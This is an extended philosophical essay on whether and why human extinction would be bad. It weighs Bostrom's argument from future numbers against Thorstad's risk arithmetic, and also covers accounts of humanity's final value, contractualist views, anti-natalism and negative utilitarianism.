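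Another reader argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. A third reader drew the opposite conclusion from the point about divided space. If thousands of groups settle the stars, their successes and failures will tend to average out, so the total might be hard to influence. The most important thing would then be to survive until the settlers leave.

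The political difficulty seems the most serious of these for anyone who wants to act on MacAskill and Assadi's advice. They recommend working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, but people disagree deeply about which changes would be improvements. The averaging point is weaker, because the average depends on who settles space and with what values.

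Cotton-Barratt's defence may well succeed, but it substantially weakens the claim that survival comes first. If that claim is only a rule of thumb, it has exceptions, and people should reject a safety measure whenever they can see that it would do more harm than good.

### What continuing danger does to the sum

Bostrom's trade also assumes that humanity can expect a very long future once it gets past the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts the total view and expected value, so his objection is only to the arithmetic.

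Suppose that each century of human life has a value of 1 and that each century, including this one, carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity has a 0.8 chance of surviving this century, a 0.64 chance of surviving the next as well, and so on. The expected value of the future is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, which adds up to 4. If people cut this century's risk from 20% to 19% and later risks stay the same, the total rises to 4.05. The reduction is worth 0.05 of a century, or five more years of human life at its present value.

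If humanity were instead certain to last a billion years once it got through this century, the same percentage point would be worth 10 million years, which is two million times as much. The difference comes from continuing danger. People who survive this century must also survive each later one, and at a 20% risk per century they are unlikely to do so for long.

In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%, and eliminating it is worth only one century. High estimates of extinction risk therefore don't strengthen the case for reducing it by a given proportion, and they weaken the case for reducing it by a given number of percentage points. This is a problem for people who cite high estimates in support of the argument from numbers, such as Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

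Reducing risk is worth somewhat more if future centuries are better or more populous than this one. Suppose that value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times as much as the present century if the risk in every century was 20% before the cut. If it was 0.2%, the same cut is worth nearly 50,000 times as much as the present century. The value of reducing risk is therefore vast again, but only for people who already think humanity is fairly safe.

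Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. He starts with a calculation from a later paper by Bostrom, who supposed that a billion people will live on Earth at any time over the next billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each, so cutting extinction risk by "one-millionth of one percentage point" is worth 100 million lives.

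Thorstad points out that this seemingly tiny cut applies to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must fall below about two in a million. No generation can achieve this alone, because it has little control over the risks that people will face a million years later.

His next example is a proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing biological disasters. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assessed it, assumed that the spending would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its present level, and that 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years if no such catastrophe happened. On their most favourable estimate of the risk, the programme would save a year of life for about 12 cents.

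Thorstad then adds other dangers, bringing the total risk to 20% a century, and the cost rises to $50. If the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $250. By comparison, the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

Finally, he objects that the argument often confuses how many people the universe could support with how many will probably live. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries and are still falling elsewhere. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. MacAskill has written of a future containing five million groups of 10 billion people each, but on this projection there would be only two or three such groups.

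Thorstad accepts that a projection spanning centuries deserves some doubt. Digital minds could also change the result completely, because their makers could design them to multiply. But a case for survival that relies on such minds also relies on a technology that might endanger humanity, and on the view that their lives would count as ours do.

### If the danger passes

The usual reply to the problem of continuing risk is that humanity is in a "time of perils", an idea associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan. People have gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it. On this view, if they survive the next few centuries, they will become wiser or better protected, and the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

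*High risk, low reward* calculates how much this would help. The table assumes a 20% risk in each dangerous century and shows the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The figures are in centuries of human life at its present value.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
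| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply works if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, and making this century safer makes little difference to what comes afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces it for a weekend should do almost anything to stay alive, while the one who faces it for a year has more reason to enjoy the days she is likely to have.

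Sagan and Ord expect the danger to pass soon because of growing wisdom, but Thorstad complains that they say little about how wisdom would reduce the risk so far and so fast. He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In that model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a society that spends its resources well will devote more and more of them to safety.

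In the model, the danger comes from consumption, whereas Ord and others mainly fear new technology. Safety research can also create risks. For example, a machine that could deflect asteroids from the Earth could also push one towards it. And no country gets the full benefit of making the world safer, so countries will probably spend too little on safety.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from such natural threats at only about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop an AI system that had taken control of the Earth.

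Thorstad sets aside one possible route to safety, in which advanced AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to control every other risk. This might end the dangerous period quickly, but the authority would closely resemble the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example, and people would have to ask what they had lost because of it.

None of these objections shows that the danger won't pass, and a defender of the argument from numbers doesn't need to be confident that it will. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1% chance that risk will fall to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries. If it does, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000 centuries. Multiplying by 1% still leaves 160 centuries, far more than the cut is worth if the danger never ends. The expected value is therefore still very large despite Thorstad's objection, but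 almost all of it comes from a possibility that she thinks is 99% likely to be false.

### When tiny probabilities take over

The same reasoning applies to chances far smaller than 1%. On Bostrom's higher estimate, a single century of settlement across the supercluster would contain 10³⁸ lives. A project with one chance in 10³⁰ of making that century possible would have an expected value of 100 million lives. A government that followed the calculation would fund this project ahead of a vaccine certain to save 50 million people.

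Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. An option with a tiny chance of success beats any ordinary benefit if the prize is large enough. Anyone who rejects this result has to give up or revise a premise, most likely the rule that a chance is worth its probability multiplied by the size of the prize.

Part of the trouble is that nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of one in 10³⁰ from one in 10⁴⁰, or show that the project is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it. Thorstad's three corrections show how easily the estimates can go wrong even for familiar risks. But better evidence wouldn't solve the whole problem. Even if everyone knew that the one-in-10³⁰ figure was right, the calculation would still favour the project over the vaccine.

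A ceiling on value would solve this problem. Suppose total well-being can grow without limit but its value levels off, with each additional billion happy people adding less than the billion before. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,000 times some present sacrifice, then nobody should make that sacrifice for a chance smaller than one in 1,000. People could still care a great deal about a 1% risk of extinction while ignoring the project with one chance in 10³⁰.

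The ceiling has other problems besides the one about bad futures. It makes the importance of helping someone today depend on how much happiness exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and on distant planets. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this seems absurd. The ceiling may also fail to prevent fanaticism. If the universe already contains a huge amount of happiness because aliens are common, humans can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that levels off is almost a straight line, so very large gains again count nearly in proportion to their size.

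The ceiling would also weaken the argument it was meant to rescue. Bostrom's numbers matter because each additional trillion lives is supposed to add as much value as the trillion before. If value levels off, most of those lives add almost nothing, and a long and happy future on Earth might be nearly as good as one that fills the supercluster. We would still have strong reasons to prevent extinction, but the possibility of 10³⁸ future lives would no longer be one of them.

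### Heavy weight, and how heavy

The argument from numbers can give survival heavy weight but not absolute priority, because it measures survival and every other good on the same scale. The two readings may still lead to the same choice in practice when the other good benefits only people now alive. But when that good would last as long as humanity does, the size of the future cancels out, as in Case A, so a lasting 5% loss can outweigh a 1% risk of extinction however many people are to come.

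The argument also doesn't support the prohibition on gambling. Anyone who cares only about the expected number and quality of future lives should build the technology in Case A, at a 1% risk of extinction, because 1.04 is more than 1. Bostrom's reasoning rules out only risks whose expected losses exceed their expected gains, though his conclusion is sometimes taken as a reason never to risk extinction.

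The weight we should give survival depends on how long the danger lasts and how many people are likely to be born, and estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. Even the low estimates leave a great deal at stake. If Geruso and Spears are right that only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, extinction today would prevent about three lives for every person it killed.

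## Is humanity worth preserving for its own sake?

Many philosophers want humanity to survive but deny that adding a happy life in itself makes the world better. They reject the first premise of the argument from numbers, so they need another account of what extinction would destroy. Others accept that premise but suspect that it leaves out part of what would make extinction bad. That missing part could be the extra evil *w* from Case A, which changes the answer only if it exceeds about four times the value of the whole future.

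### Final value without more people

Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), relies on a common view about having children. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who is certain to be miserable, but they don't think a couple has a moral reason to have a child merely because the child would be happy. Frick compares well-being to promises. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just so that more promises will be kept. Likewise, he argues, we have reason to make people happy if they exist, but no reason to create them just because they would be happy.

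He also objects to what he calls the Argument from Additional Lives, which holds that we should prevent extinction so that more happy people will live. As Finneron-Burns explains, if only the number of happy lives mattered, trillions of people living at once and then dying out would be as good as the same number living over a much longer period. Few people who want humanity to survive would be content with that. Another philosopher, Owen Clifton, objects on different grounds in an abstract published by Queen's University. A dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet failing to prevent extinction seems terrible only if the lost future would have been utopian.

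Frick proposes instead that humanity has final value, as great works of art, natural wonders and cultures do. He points to our capacities for complex language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art, music and science, and our sense of history. Someone who appreciates this value will want humanity to last, but need not want as many people as possible to exist.

Finneron-Burns agrees that people can want the Great Sphinx of Giza to last without wanting a second Sphinx. But humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees keep replacing the old ones. If Frick's reason to preserve humanity never requires anyone to create people, it permits extinction. If it sometimes does, he has to say how many people humanity needs.

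The forest comparison seems to help Frick more than it hurts him. A forester can plant trees for the sake of the forest without thinking that every extra tree makes the world better, and she doesn't need to know how many trees it takes to make a forest. Frick can also agree with Parfit about the three outcomes without counting future lives. If the 1% who survive a nuclear war recover, humanity's final value survives with them, but a war that kills everyone destroys it.

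Mogensen raises a more technical problem. People who share Frick's view of procreation often hold that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The worlds with and without her must then be hard to rank rather than exactly equal in value. If they were equal, adding Ann with a good life and adding Ann with a very good life would both be equal to adding nobody, and so equal to each other, which they aren't. When two worlds are hard to rank, a modest improvement to one doesn't settle which is better. So a future with billions of extra people may be neither better nor worse than extinction, even when the final value of humanity is included. Frick could still say that we have a moral reason to preserve humanity, but he would find it harder to show that survival is better overall.

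Frick doesn't give survival absolute priority. He thinks the reason to preserve humanity "would presumably be outweighed or cancelled" if our descendants' lives were not worth living. He wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state. Someone could hold that only terrible suffering, and no amount of knowledge or freedom, can outweigh the value of humanity's survival. But that would need a separate argument, because cherishing something doesn't usually mean putting it above everything else. For example, a city can cherish its cathedral without being willing to close its hospitals to pay for a new roof.

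Machines or heavily altered descendants might have every capacity on Frick's list, and so would presumably have final value too. But their existence wouldn't necessarily preserve *humanity's* final value. If a museum burns a Rembrandt and buys a Vermeer, it still has a great painting, but it has lost the Rembrandt. At the end of his paper, Frick asks what the survival of humanity consists in, but leaves the question open.

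### Keeping what already exists

In an essay published in 2012, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general principle that would explain what is wrong with burning the Rembrandt. He thought we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when destroying them would make room for something better. He also thought we should value them for themselves and not just as ways to bring goodness or beauty into the world.

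Cohen distinguished valuing a thing for its connection to oneself from valuing it as the particular thing it is. Someone might value a chipped teapot because it was her grandmother's, but anyone can value the Grand Canyon. If humanity is like the Grand Canyon, even an impartial judge has a reason to preserve it. Bernard Williams's thought that it matters *to us* who does the thinking and composing is closer to valuing the teapot.

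Cohen's principle gives people a direct reason to object to being replaced by better beings, because even a superior replacement doesn't make up for losing the original. The principle is harder to apply to gradual change. If each generation altered itself slightly, nobody would destroy humanity, but after a thousand years little of what Cohen wanted to keep might remain.

Mogensen doubts that humanity qualifies for this protection. Cohen meant his principle to protect things that are valuable on the whole, so it doesn't cover unjust institutions, even if they are valuable in some respects. Humans are capable of profound evil and of indifference to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended", because the species had lost its worthy status. That judgement seems too harsh, since the victims belonged to the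 species as much as the killers did.

Mogensen's other argument is harder to answer. If the future would contain so much suffering that the total view recommends extinction, that suffering would itself be strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole. The conservative's principle of keeping what is valuable might then not apply to humanity in the very case where she needs it to tip the balance towards survival.

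The principle may also apply to much besides humanity. Mogensen cites research finding that mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct over the past 500 years at rates at least as high as those of the five great mass extinctions. If species and ecosystems are valuable in themselves, a follower of Cohen has reason to preserve them as well as humanity, which endangers many of them. The new species that will eventually evolve wouldn't comfort her much, because she cares about the ones that exist now.

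Cohen's principle therefore gives us a strong reason to preserve humanity, but it doesn't rank survival above every other good. In Case A, someone who accepts the principle would probably demand more than a 5% improvement before accepting a 1% risk of extinction, but she could accept that risk for a large enough improvement without violating the principle.

### How the living depend on the unborn

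Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He takes another case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody dies early, but people have become infertile and no one has been born for 25 years, so the people now alive will be the last.

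Scheffler thinks most people in these situations would be sad, and many would also lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher whose work might take fifty years to produce a cure would have little reason to continue, and so would someone working for a distant political reform. He suspects much else would also seem less worthwhile, including art and scholarship with no practical goal.

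The infertility case is especially useful because it involves no violent or early deaths. Everyone now alive will die anyway, and people who know this still find their work worth doing. If they would despair at having no successors, in one respect the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to them than their own survival. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, describes Scheffler as arguing that we value the future more than the present, though we don't immediately notice this and our behaviour seems to suggest the opposite.

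Scheffler's argument depends on a prediction about how people would react, for which there is only indirect evidence. Schubert and colleagues asked participants about a sterility version of Parfit's comparison, which is close to the infertility case, and most didn't find extinction uniquely bad. But the question was which of two differences in badness was greater, not whether participants would still care about their work.

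Even if Scheffler is right about the psychology, he has shown only that we need successors, not that their existence matters more than anything else. A cellist needs strings to play, but the strings don't matter more than the music. Some goods also depend very little on what happens after we die. In the infertile world, a nurse would still have good reason to relieve a patient's pain, and friends could still enjoy each other's company.

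It is also unclear how many generations of successors people need. People who know some astronomy know that humanity will end eventually, but few give up their work because of it. Finding a cure for cancer in 2050 would be well worthwhile even if humanity died out in 2300. Scheffler's argument is therefore strongest for the next few generations and much weaker for the distant future, where Bostrom finds nearly all the value.

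In *A Good Exit*, Toby Handfield argues that extinction will be very bad for a significant number of people but "need not be utterly catastrophic". This conclusion follows naturally from the view that survival matters because it benefits the living.

Scheffler goes further in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), arguing that the value of humanity itself also gives us reason to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, whatever our attachments. But he adds that future people should live in conditions that allow them to flourish, and says we are not concerned "solely with humanity's bare survival", so his argument does not support survival under all conditions.

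Scheffler's argument from attachment could cover some altered descendants. Knutzen (2023) points out in *Unfinished Business* that Scheffler thinks people are attached to a form of life with a particular culture and history, not just to a biological species. Descendants with altered bodies could continue that form of life. Whether machines could continue it probably depends on which part of it someone cares about. A physicist might be happy for machines to finish her theory, but a parent who hoped for grandchildren wouldn't accept machines as a substitute.

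### Debts to the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that we would wrong the dead if everyone alive agreed to have no more children and let humanity end. Nobody living would have a complaint, and the people who might have been born would never exist to make one. But many of the dead "sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity", and Kaczmarek and Beard think those sacrifices are worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. They also think that by accepting the benefits, we have taken on a duty to make good use of them.

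One of the two criticisms of this argument in Finneron-Burns's *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022) is that "realising the benefits of a sacrifice" is ambiguous. If a woman died in 1943 resisting an occupying army, and her grandchildren have lived in freedom for decades, then in one sense her sacrifice has already achieved its purpose. Kaczmarek and Beard need the more demanding view that we let her down if we don't keep adding to the benefits.

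She also criticizes them for assuming, without support, that people benefit from being brought into existence. If someone who is never conceived loses nothing, then ending humanity doesn't deprive any future person of what the dead worked for.

Even if these criticisms fail, the duty has limits. Many people who made sacrifices did so for their children, their city or their faith, and probably never thought about the species. Some died for freedom, and preserving humanity under a permanent tyranny would conflict with what they died for. We may owe the dead a serious effort to keep humanity going, but their hopes conflict, so our duty to them can't require us to put survival above everything else.

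Their hopes also affect which descendants would count. The woman in the resistance would probably have been glad of descendants who lived to 200 and never got ill, but she would have had less reason to be glad of machines that knew her only from an archive.

### Unfinished business

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett didn't think the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them, but he thought it would be a shame if humanity's story ended soon. He wrote in 1978 that it had been an exciting story and that some of its long-term endeavours weren't complete. He treated this as a personal preference, but Knutzen tries to turn it into a reason that other people should accept.

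The argument depends on a distinction between projects worth continuing and those worth completing. Science has a goal, a systematic understanding of nature, and people can get closer to it. Art may have no such goal. Picasso is supposed to have said, after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It might be good for people to make art forever, but they could never complete it. Scheffler's argument from attachment mainly supports keeping what we already care about, so a culture that never changed would mostly satisfy it. Knutzen thinks progress itself matters, if the goal is worth reaching.

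Wanting to know whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe could be a reason to want humanity to continue. Justice is a less suitable reason, though it may be a more urgent goal. We should make sure that future people have enough to eat, but we don't need to create them in order to feed them.

Knutzen compares such projects to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. If the team eventually wins, the early runners share in the victory even though they didn't live to see it. But someone who never ran can also want the team to win.

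Knutzen responds to the objection that valuing scientific progress is just another way of valuing well-being, since progress makes people's lives better. If future people discovered a single theory of all the physical forces but were no happier as a result, the discovery would still seem to make humanity's future more meaningful.

Knutzen raises another objection by imagining a chain of people holding lights. They form a beautiful pattern visible only from space, but nobody is there to see it, and the people in the chain get nothing out of it. Making the pattern would be pointless, and perhaps progress that doesn't improve anyone's life is equally pointless. Knutzen replies that scientists, unlike the people in the chain, have good reason to value what they pursue and can find meaning in pursuing it. That is a fair answer for someone who already thinks knowledge is valuable for its own sake,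 but it won't persuade anyone who thinks only well-being matters.

However strong this reason is, it doesn't put survival first. Knutzen accepts that considerations of well-being might almost always outweigh it. It can even favour a shorter future, because one in which humanity reached its full cultural potential would be more meaningful than a long period of stagnation. Someone who cared mainly about finishing science might also accept some risk of extinction for a technology that greatly sped up discovery.

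Knutzen writes of future human beings carrying the baton forward, but understanding nature doesn't seem to require a human body. Altered descendants could do it, and perhaps machines could too. It is less clear whether a discovery made by machines would be our achievement, since a relay team that used a motorcycle for the last leg would not win the race by reaching the finishing line.

### How much is the extra value worth?

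In *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024), James Fanciullo challenges the accounts of Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard, who all think survival has some value beyond the well-being of future people. He asks how large this extra value is.

Fanciullo begins with a choice between extinction and an endless future in which every life is miserable. In the extinction case, the last generation has no children and lives out its natural lifespan. He thinks extinction is clearly better, and expects the people he criticises to agree. He also expects them to prefer extinction if every future life falls just short of being worth living, and survival if every life is only just worth living. If we start with the better of those last two futures and make one life at a time slightly worse until none is worth living, survival must at some point stop being better than extinction.

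Suppose there will be 10 billion future lives, each worth either +1 or −1. If only well-being matters, survival stops being better once half the lives are bad. If humanity's existence adds a million units of value, survival remains better until the bad lives outnumber the good ones by a million. If it adds a billion units, the threshold is a billion. Fanciullo objects that nobody has a principled reason to choose one figure over another. If someone thinks survival is worth having even when every life is slightly bad, Fanciullo can make the same argument with worse lives.

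One reply is that humanity's extra value exists only if future lives are, on balance, worth living. Fanciullo objects that one slightly worse life could then remove this value, so the value must be small. But a condition for having something doesn't determine how much it is worth. One more mistake can make someone fail a driving test, yet a licence is worth far more than avoiding one mistake. The size of the extra value also matters when taking risks. Two people who agree about which futures are better than extinction could still disagree about Case A because one of them thinks extinction would destroy much more value.

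It would still be odd if a vast amount of value disappeared because one person's life got slightly worse. Defenders could avoid this by letting the value grow gradually as people's lives improve, but they would then have to say how quickly it grows. In a later paper, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo himself concludes that many views that make the extra value conditional can avoid this kind of objection entirely. He thinks these views have drawbacks of their own and face a further challenge.

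Defenders could also say that survival and extinction are sometimes only imprecisely equal. In an example Fanciullo takes from Parfit, perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but one more good paper wouldn't have made Einstein greater than Bach, so they weren't exactly equal either. Similarly, a future with slightly more bad lives than good ones might be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. But if extinction is better when *every* life is bad, it must become better at some point as the share of bad lives grows, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to find that point.

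A simpler reply is that the extra value has a definite size, but we don't know what it is. Fanciullo accepts that this is possible and doesn't claim to have proved the accounts false. But he thinks the difficulty should make us suspicious of them, especially since a view that counts only well-being gives straightforward answers.

That comparison seems too favourable to his own view. Someone who counts only well-being still has to decide which lives are barely worth living, and how much joy makes up for a year of severe pain. Those judgements look no less arbitrary. People also weigh liberty against security without a formula, and few conclude that either is worthless.

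Absolute priority would avoid the problem. If humanity's existence outranked any amount of well-being, survival would be better than extinction at every point on Fanciullo's scale, but only because it would be better even if every future life were miserable. Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard avoid that conclusion by caring about how well future people live, but this leaves them without an agreed figure for *w*. Someone who thinks humanity's final value is worth half as much as all future well-being should build the technology in Case A, while someone who thinks it is worth ten times as much should refuse. None of these accounts gives either of them a way to show that the other is wrong.

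## Could human extinction be neutral, or even good?

Fanciullo asks how much extra value humanity has, and some philosophers come close to saying it has none. They think causing extinction is wrong only because of what it does to people who exist, so a gentle end that everyone had agreed to might not be wrong. A few go further and suggest that the world might be better without human beings.

### Who could complain?

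Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, approaches the question through contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle only by pointing to a burden it would place on some individual. They can't object that it would leave the universe with less beauty or happiness, because those are impersonal values.

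Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause psychological trauma.

Only the third and fourth reasons pass the test. The end of civilisation is an impersonal loss, so it counts only if it distresses particular people. Finneron-Burns argues that the first reason fails because we wrong people by ignoring their interests, and someone we never create has none. A person has to exist before she can have any interests, so existence can't be one of them. She also warns that if possible people could object to not being created, and their objections carried much weight, almost everything we do would be wrong.

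The test's result depends on how humanity ends. Suppose everyone alive freely decides to have no children, and the last people die comfortably in old age. Nobody dies early or is forced into anything, so it is hard to see who could complain. The result changes if only most people want humanity to end this way, and they put a sterilising drug in everyone's water. Those who had hoped for children could object, and so could anyone who fell into the despair that Scheffler describes.

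Now suppose someone kills everyone instantly in their sleep. No one feels pain or has time for trauma, but every victim loses the rest of her life, so any of them could reject a principle that allowed it. The act is as wrong as any other murder of eight billion people, and ending the species makes it no worse. If another eight billion people were living safely on Mars, killing everyone on Earth would be just as wrong.

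Even if humanity ended because people stopped having children, that might wrong the dead. Finneron-Burns says we can wrong only someone "who did, does or will actually exist", and the dead did exist. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* argues that we would betray people who made sacrifices for posterity. Finneron-Burns can't dismiss this argument the way she dismisses complaints on behalf of people who will never be born. She has to show that the dead have no good complaint, which she later tried to do.

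If she is right, survival can't have absolute priority, because people may permissibly choose at least one way of going extinct. Preventing a violent extinction would still matter enormously, for the same reasons as preventing any other mass killing. Her conclusion also concerns only whether extinction is wrong. A contractualist can agree with Frick that humanity has final value and that its end would be a loss, since something can be a loss without wronging anyone.

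### Good for someone, but not better

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think contractualists can take possible people into account. They borrow an idea from a posthumous paper by Parfit. Coming into existence can be good for a person but not *better* for her than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off. Parfit still thought an outcome was worse in one way if it benefited people less than the alternative would have. On this view, an empty Earth is worse in one way than an Earth full of people who are glad to be alive, because it benefits nobody.

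Their most persuasive example is a life of unrelieved misery. They suspect Finneron-Burns would agree that we wrong someone by creating her if we know her life will be that bad. But this person would also have had no interests if we hadn't created her. If her bad life gives us a reason not to create her, we can't dismiss another possible person's good life merely because that person will exist only if we create her.

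Finneron-Burns could answer that the miserable person will exist to complain, whereas the happy person we don't create will not. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we should look at the outcome in which the happy person does exist, where she is glad to be alive and has a reason to reject any principle under which she would not have existed. So the dispute depends on whether a complaint has to come from someone who exists in the outcome people actually choose. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that their arguments couldn't force a contractualist to change her mind.

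Those who think possible people have claims to exist have a good answer to the worry that such claims would make every act wrong. They can say these claims are of a different and weaker kind than the claims of people who exist anyway. A couple who don't want a child would then do nothing wrong by not having one, however happy the child would have been.

They also question two pieces of Frick's evidence that extra happy lives are neutral. One is the common belief that nobody has a duty to have children, which may come partly from respect for people's freedom to choose. The other is that road-safety planners ignore the descendants of the people they save. Beard and Kaczmarek think this is because nobody can predict how those descendants will fare. When people can predict the effects, as with genetic screening for disabilities, they do count the well-being of those not yet born.

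Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, a contractualist wouldn't have to accept Bostrom's conclusions. In Scanlon's theory, people object to principles as individuals, so the claims of a trillion possible people can't simply be added together to outweigh those of the living. Beard and Kaczmarek's reply gives another reason why extinction would be wrong, but it doesn't give possible people the overwhelming importance they have on the total view.

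### Does it matter when the species ends?

Humanity will die out eventually, so some philosophers ask why it should matter when. James Lenman argues in *On becoming extinct* (2002) that it doesn't matter from an impersonal point of view. He thinks people can reasonably care about the survival of the species for local and personal reasons. They want successors who will remember them and value their work, much as people want children they can leave something to.

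Everyone dies eventually, but dying at 30 is much worse than dying at 80 because the person loses 50 years she would have lived. One objection is that early extinction is worse than late extinction for the same reason. But the species isn't an additional person who loses the centuries after its extinction. To say that an early end is worse, we have to count either the lives of people who are never born or the value of humanity itself, and both are in dispute.

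Still, Lenman's view doesn't imply that we should be indifferent to *when* extinction happens. Like Scheffler's argument from attachment, it gives people a strong reason to protect the next few generations and a much weaker one to care about the distant future. Lenman also thinks other concerns can outweigh the wish for successors, especially if those successors would suffer badly. If he is right, nobody needs to make large sacrifices so that humanity lasts as long as possible.

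### Is it always worse to be born?

The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks everyone would have been better off never existing. The main argument of his book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) has four premises:

1. It is bad when someone feels pain.
2. It is good when someone feels pleasure.
3. It is good when pain is absent, even if no one exists to benefit.
4. It isn't bad when pleasure is absent, unless someone exists who misses out on it.

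The first two premises are easy to accept. The third and fourth have some appeal too. We are glad that nobody is suffering on Mars, but we don't grieve for the Martians who might have enjoyed life there. These two premises would also explain the common view about having children that Frick relies on.

Benatar then compares existing with never existing. He argues that the pain in a person's life is bad, and that its absence would have been good if she had never existed, so existing has a disadvantage. The pleasure in her life is good, but its absence wouldn't have been bad if she had never existed, so existing has no advantage over never existing to offset that disadvantage. Since every actual life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, and that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people".

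*Benatar's Anti-Natalism* (Piller, 2022) compares this doctrine to the insult that someone is a waste of space. But Benatar claims only that existence was bad *for* the people who exist, and if his argument is sound, the conclusion is true even if it offends them.

Mogensen has a more serious objection, which he first makes to a simpler argument for extinction. Many people accept what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy life doesn't make it better. If humanity continues, at least a few future people will be miserable. Their misery is a reason against continuing that the happiness of other future people can't offset, so it seems humanity should die out.

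This argument assumes that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad. Mogensen shows that people who accept the asymmetry have reason to deny this. In the worlds below, positive numbers stand for lives worth living and negative numbers for lives not worth living.

| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
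| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 2 isn't worse than World 1, because it adds only lives worth living. World 3 seems better than World 2, because the same people exist and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. So World 3 can't be worse than World 1, even though it adds a miserable life and a happy life that supposedly counts for nothing.

The same reasoning works within a single life. Benatar says that a life of mild pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. Suppose Csaba has one unit of pleasure in each half of such a life. Another life, with five units of pleasure in the first half and one unit of pain in the second, seems better for him. If so, this other life can't be worse than never existing either. To reject this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that pain at one time can ever be worth bearing for greater happiness at another, or give up the ordinary assumption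 that such comparisons are consistent.

This objection works only when the good is large enough to make up for the bad. If Beom-seok lived in extreme agony in World 3, World 3 might not be better than World 2, and the argument would fail. The objection also doesn't show that extinction would be bad, because extra happy lives can neutralise good things too, as Mogensen argued against Frick.

Benatar also argues separately that the quality of our lives is appalling, as Sullivan-Bissett explains in *Better to Return Whence We Came*. This argument depends much more on evidence. Mogensen cites an international survey in which about 84% of people said they were very happy or quite happy. Benatar thinks people overrate their lives, and he may be right to some extent. But for almost all lives to be bad, most people would have to be seriously mistaken about how their own lives are going.

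If Benatar is right, each new generation makes things worse, and people who put survival first have their priorities backwards. We would still have reason to prevent a violent extinction, because people who already exist have a lot to lose.

### When only suffering counts

Negative utilitarianism implies more directly that extinction could be good. On this view, one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, however much happiness it also contains. The philosopher Karl Popper inspired the view by writing that our goal should be "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all", though he later rejected this interpretation.

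In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart raised what is now the standard objection to negative utilitarianism. He imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone who goes on living will suffer at least a little, so the theory seems to imply that it would be better to use the weapon. Smart took this to show that the theory was wrong, and few philosophers now hold it.

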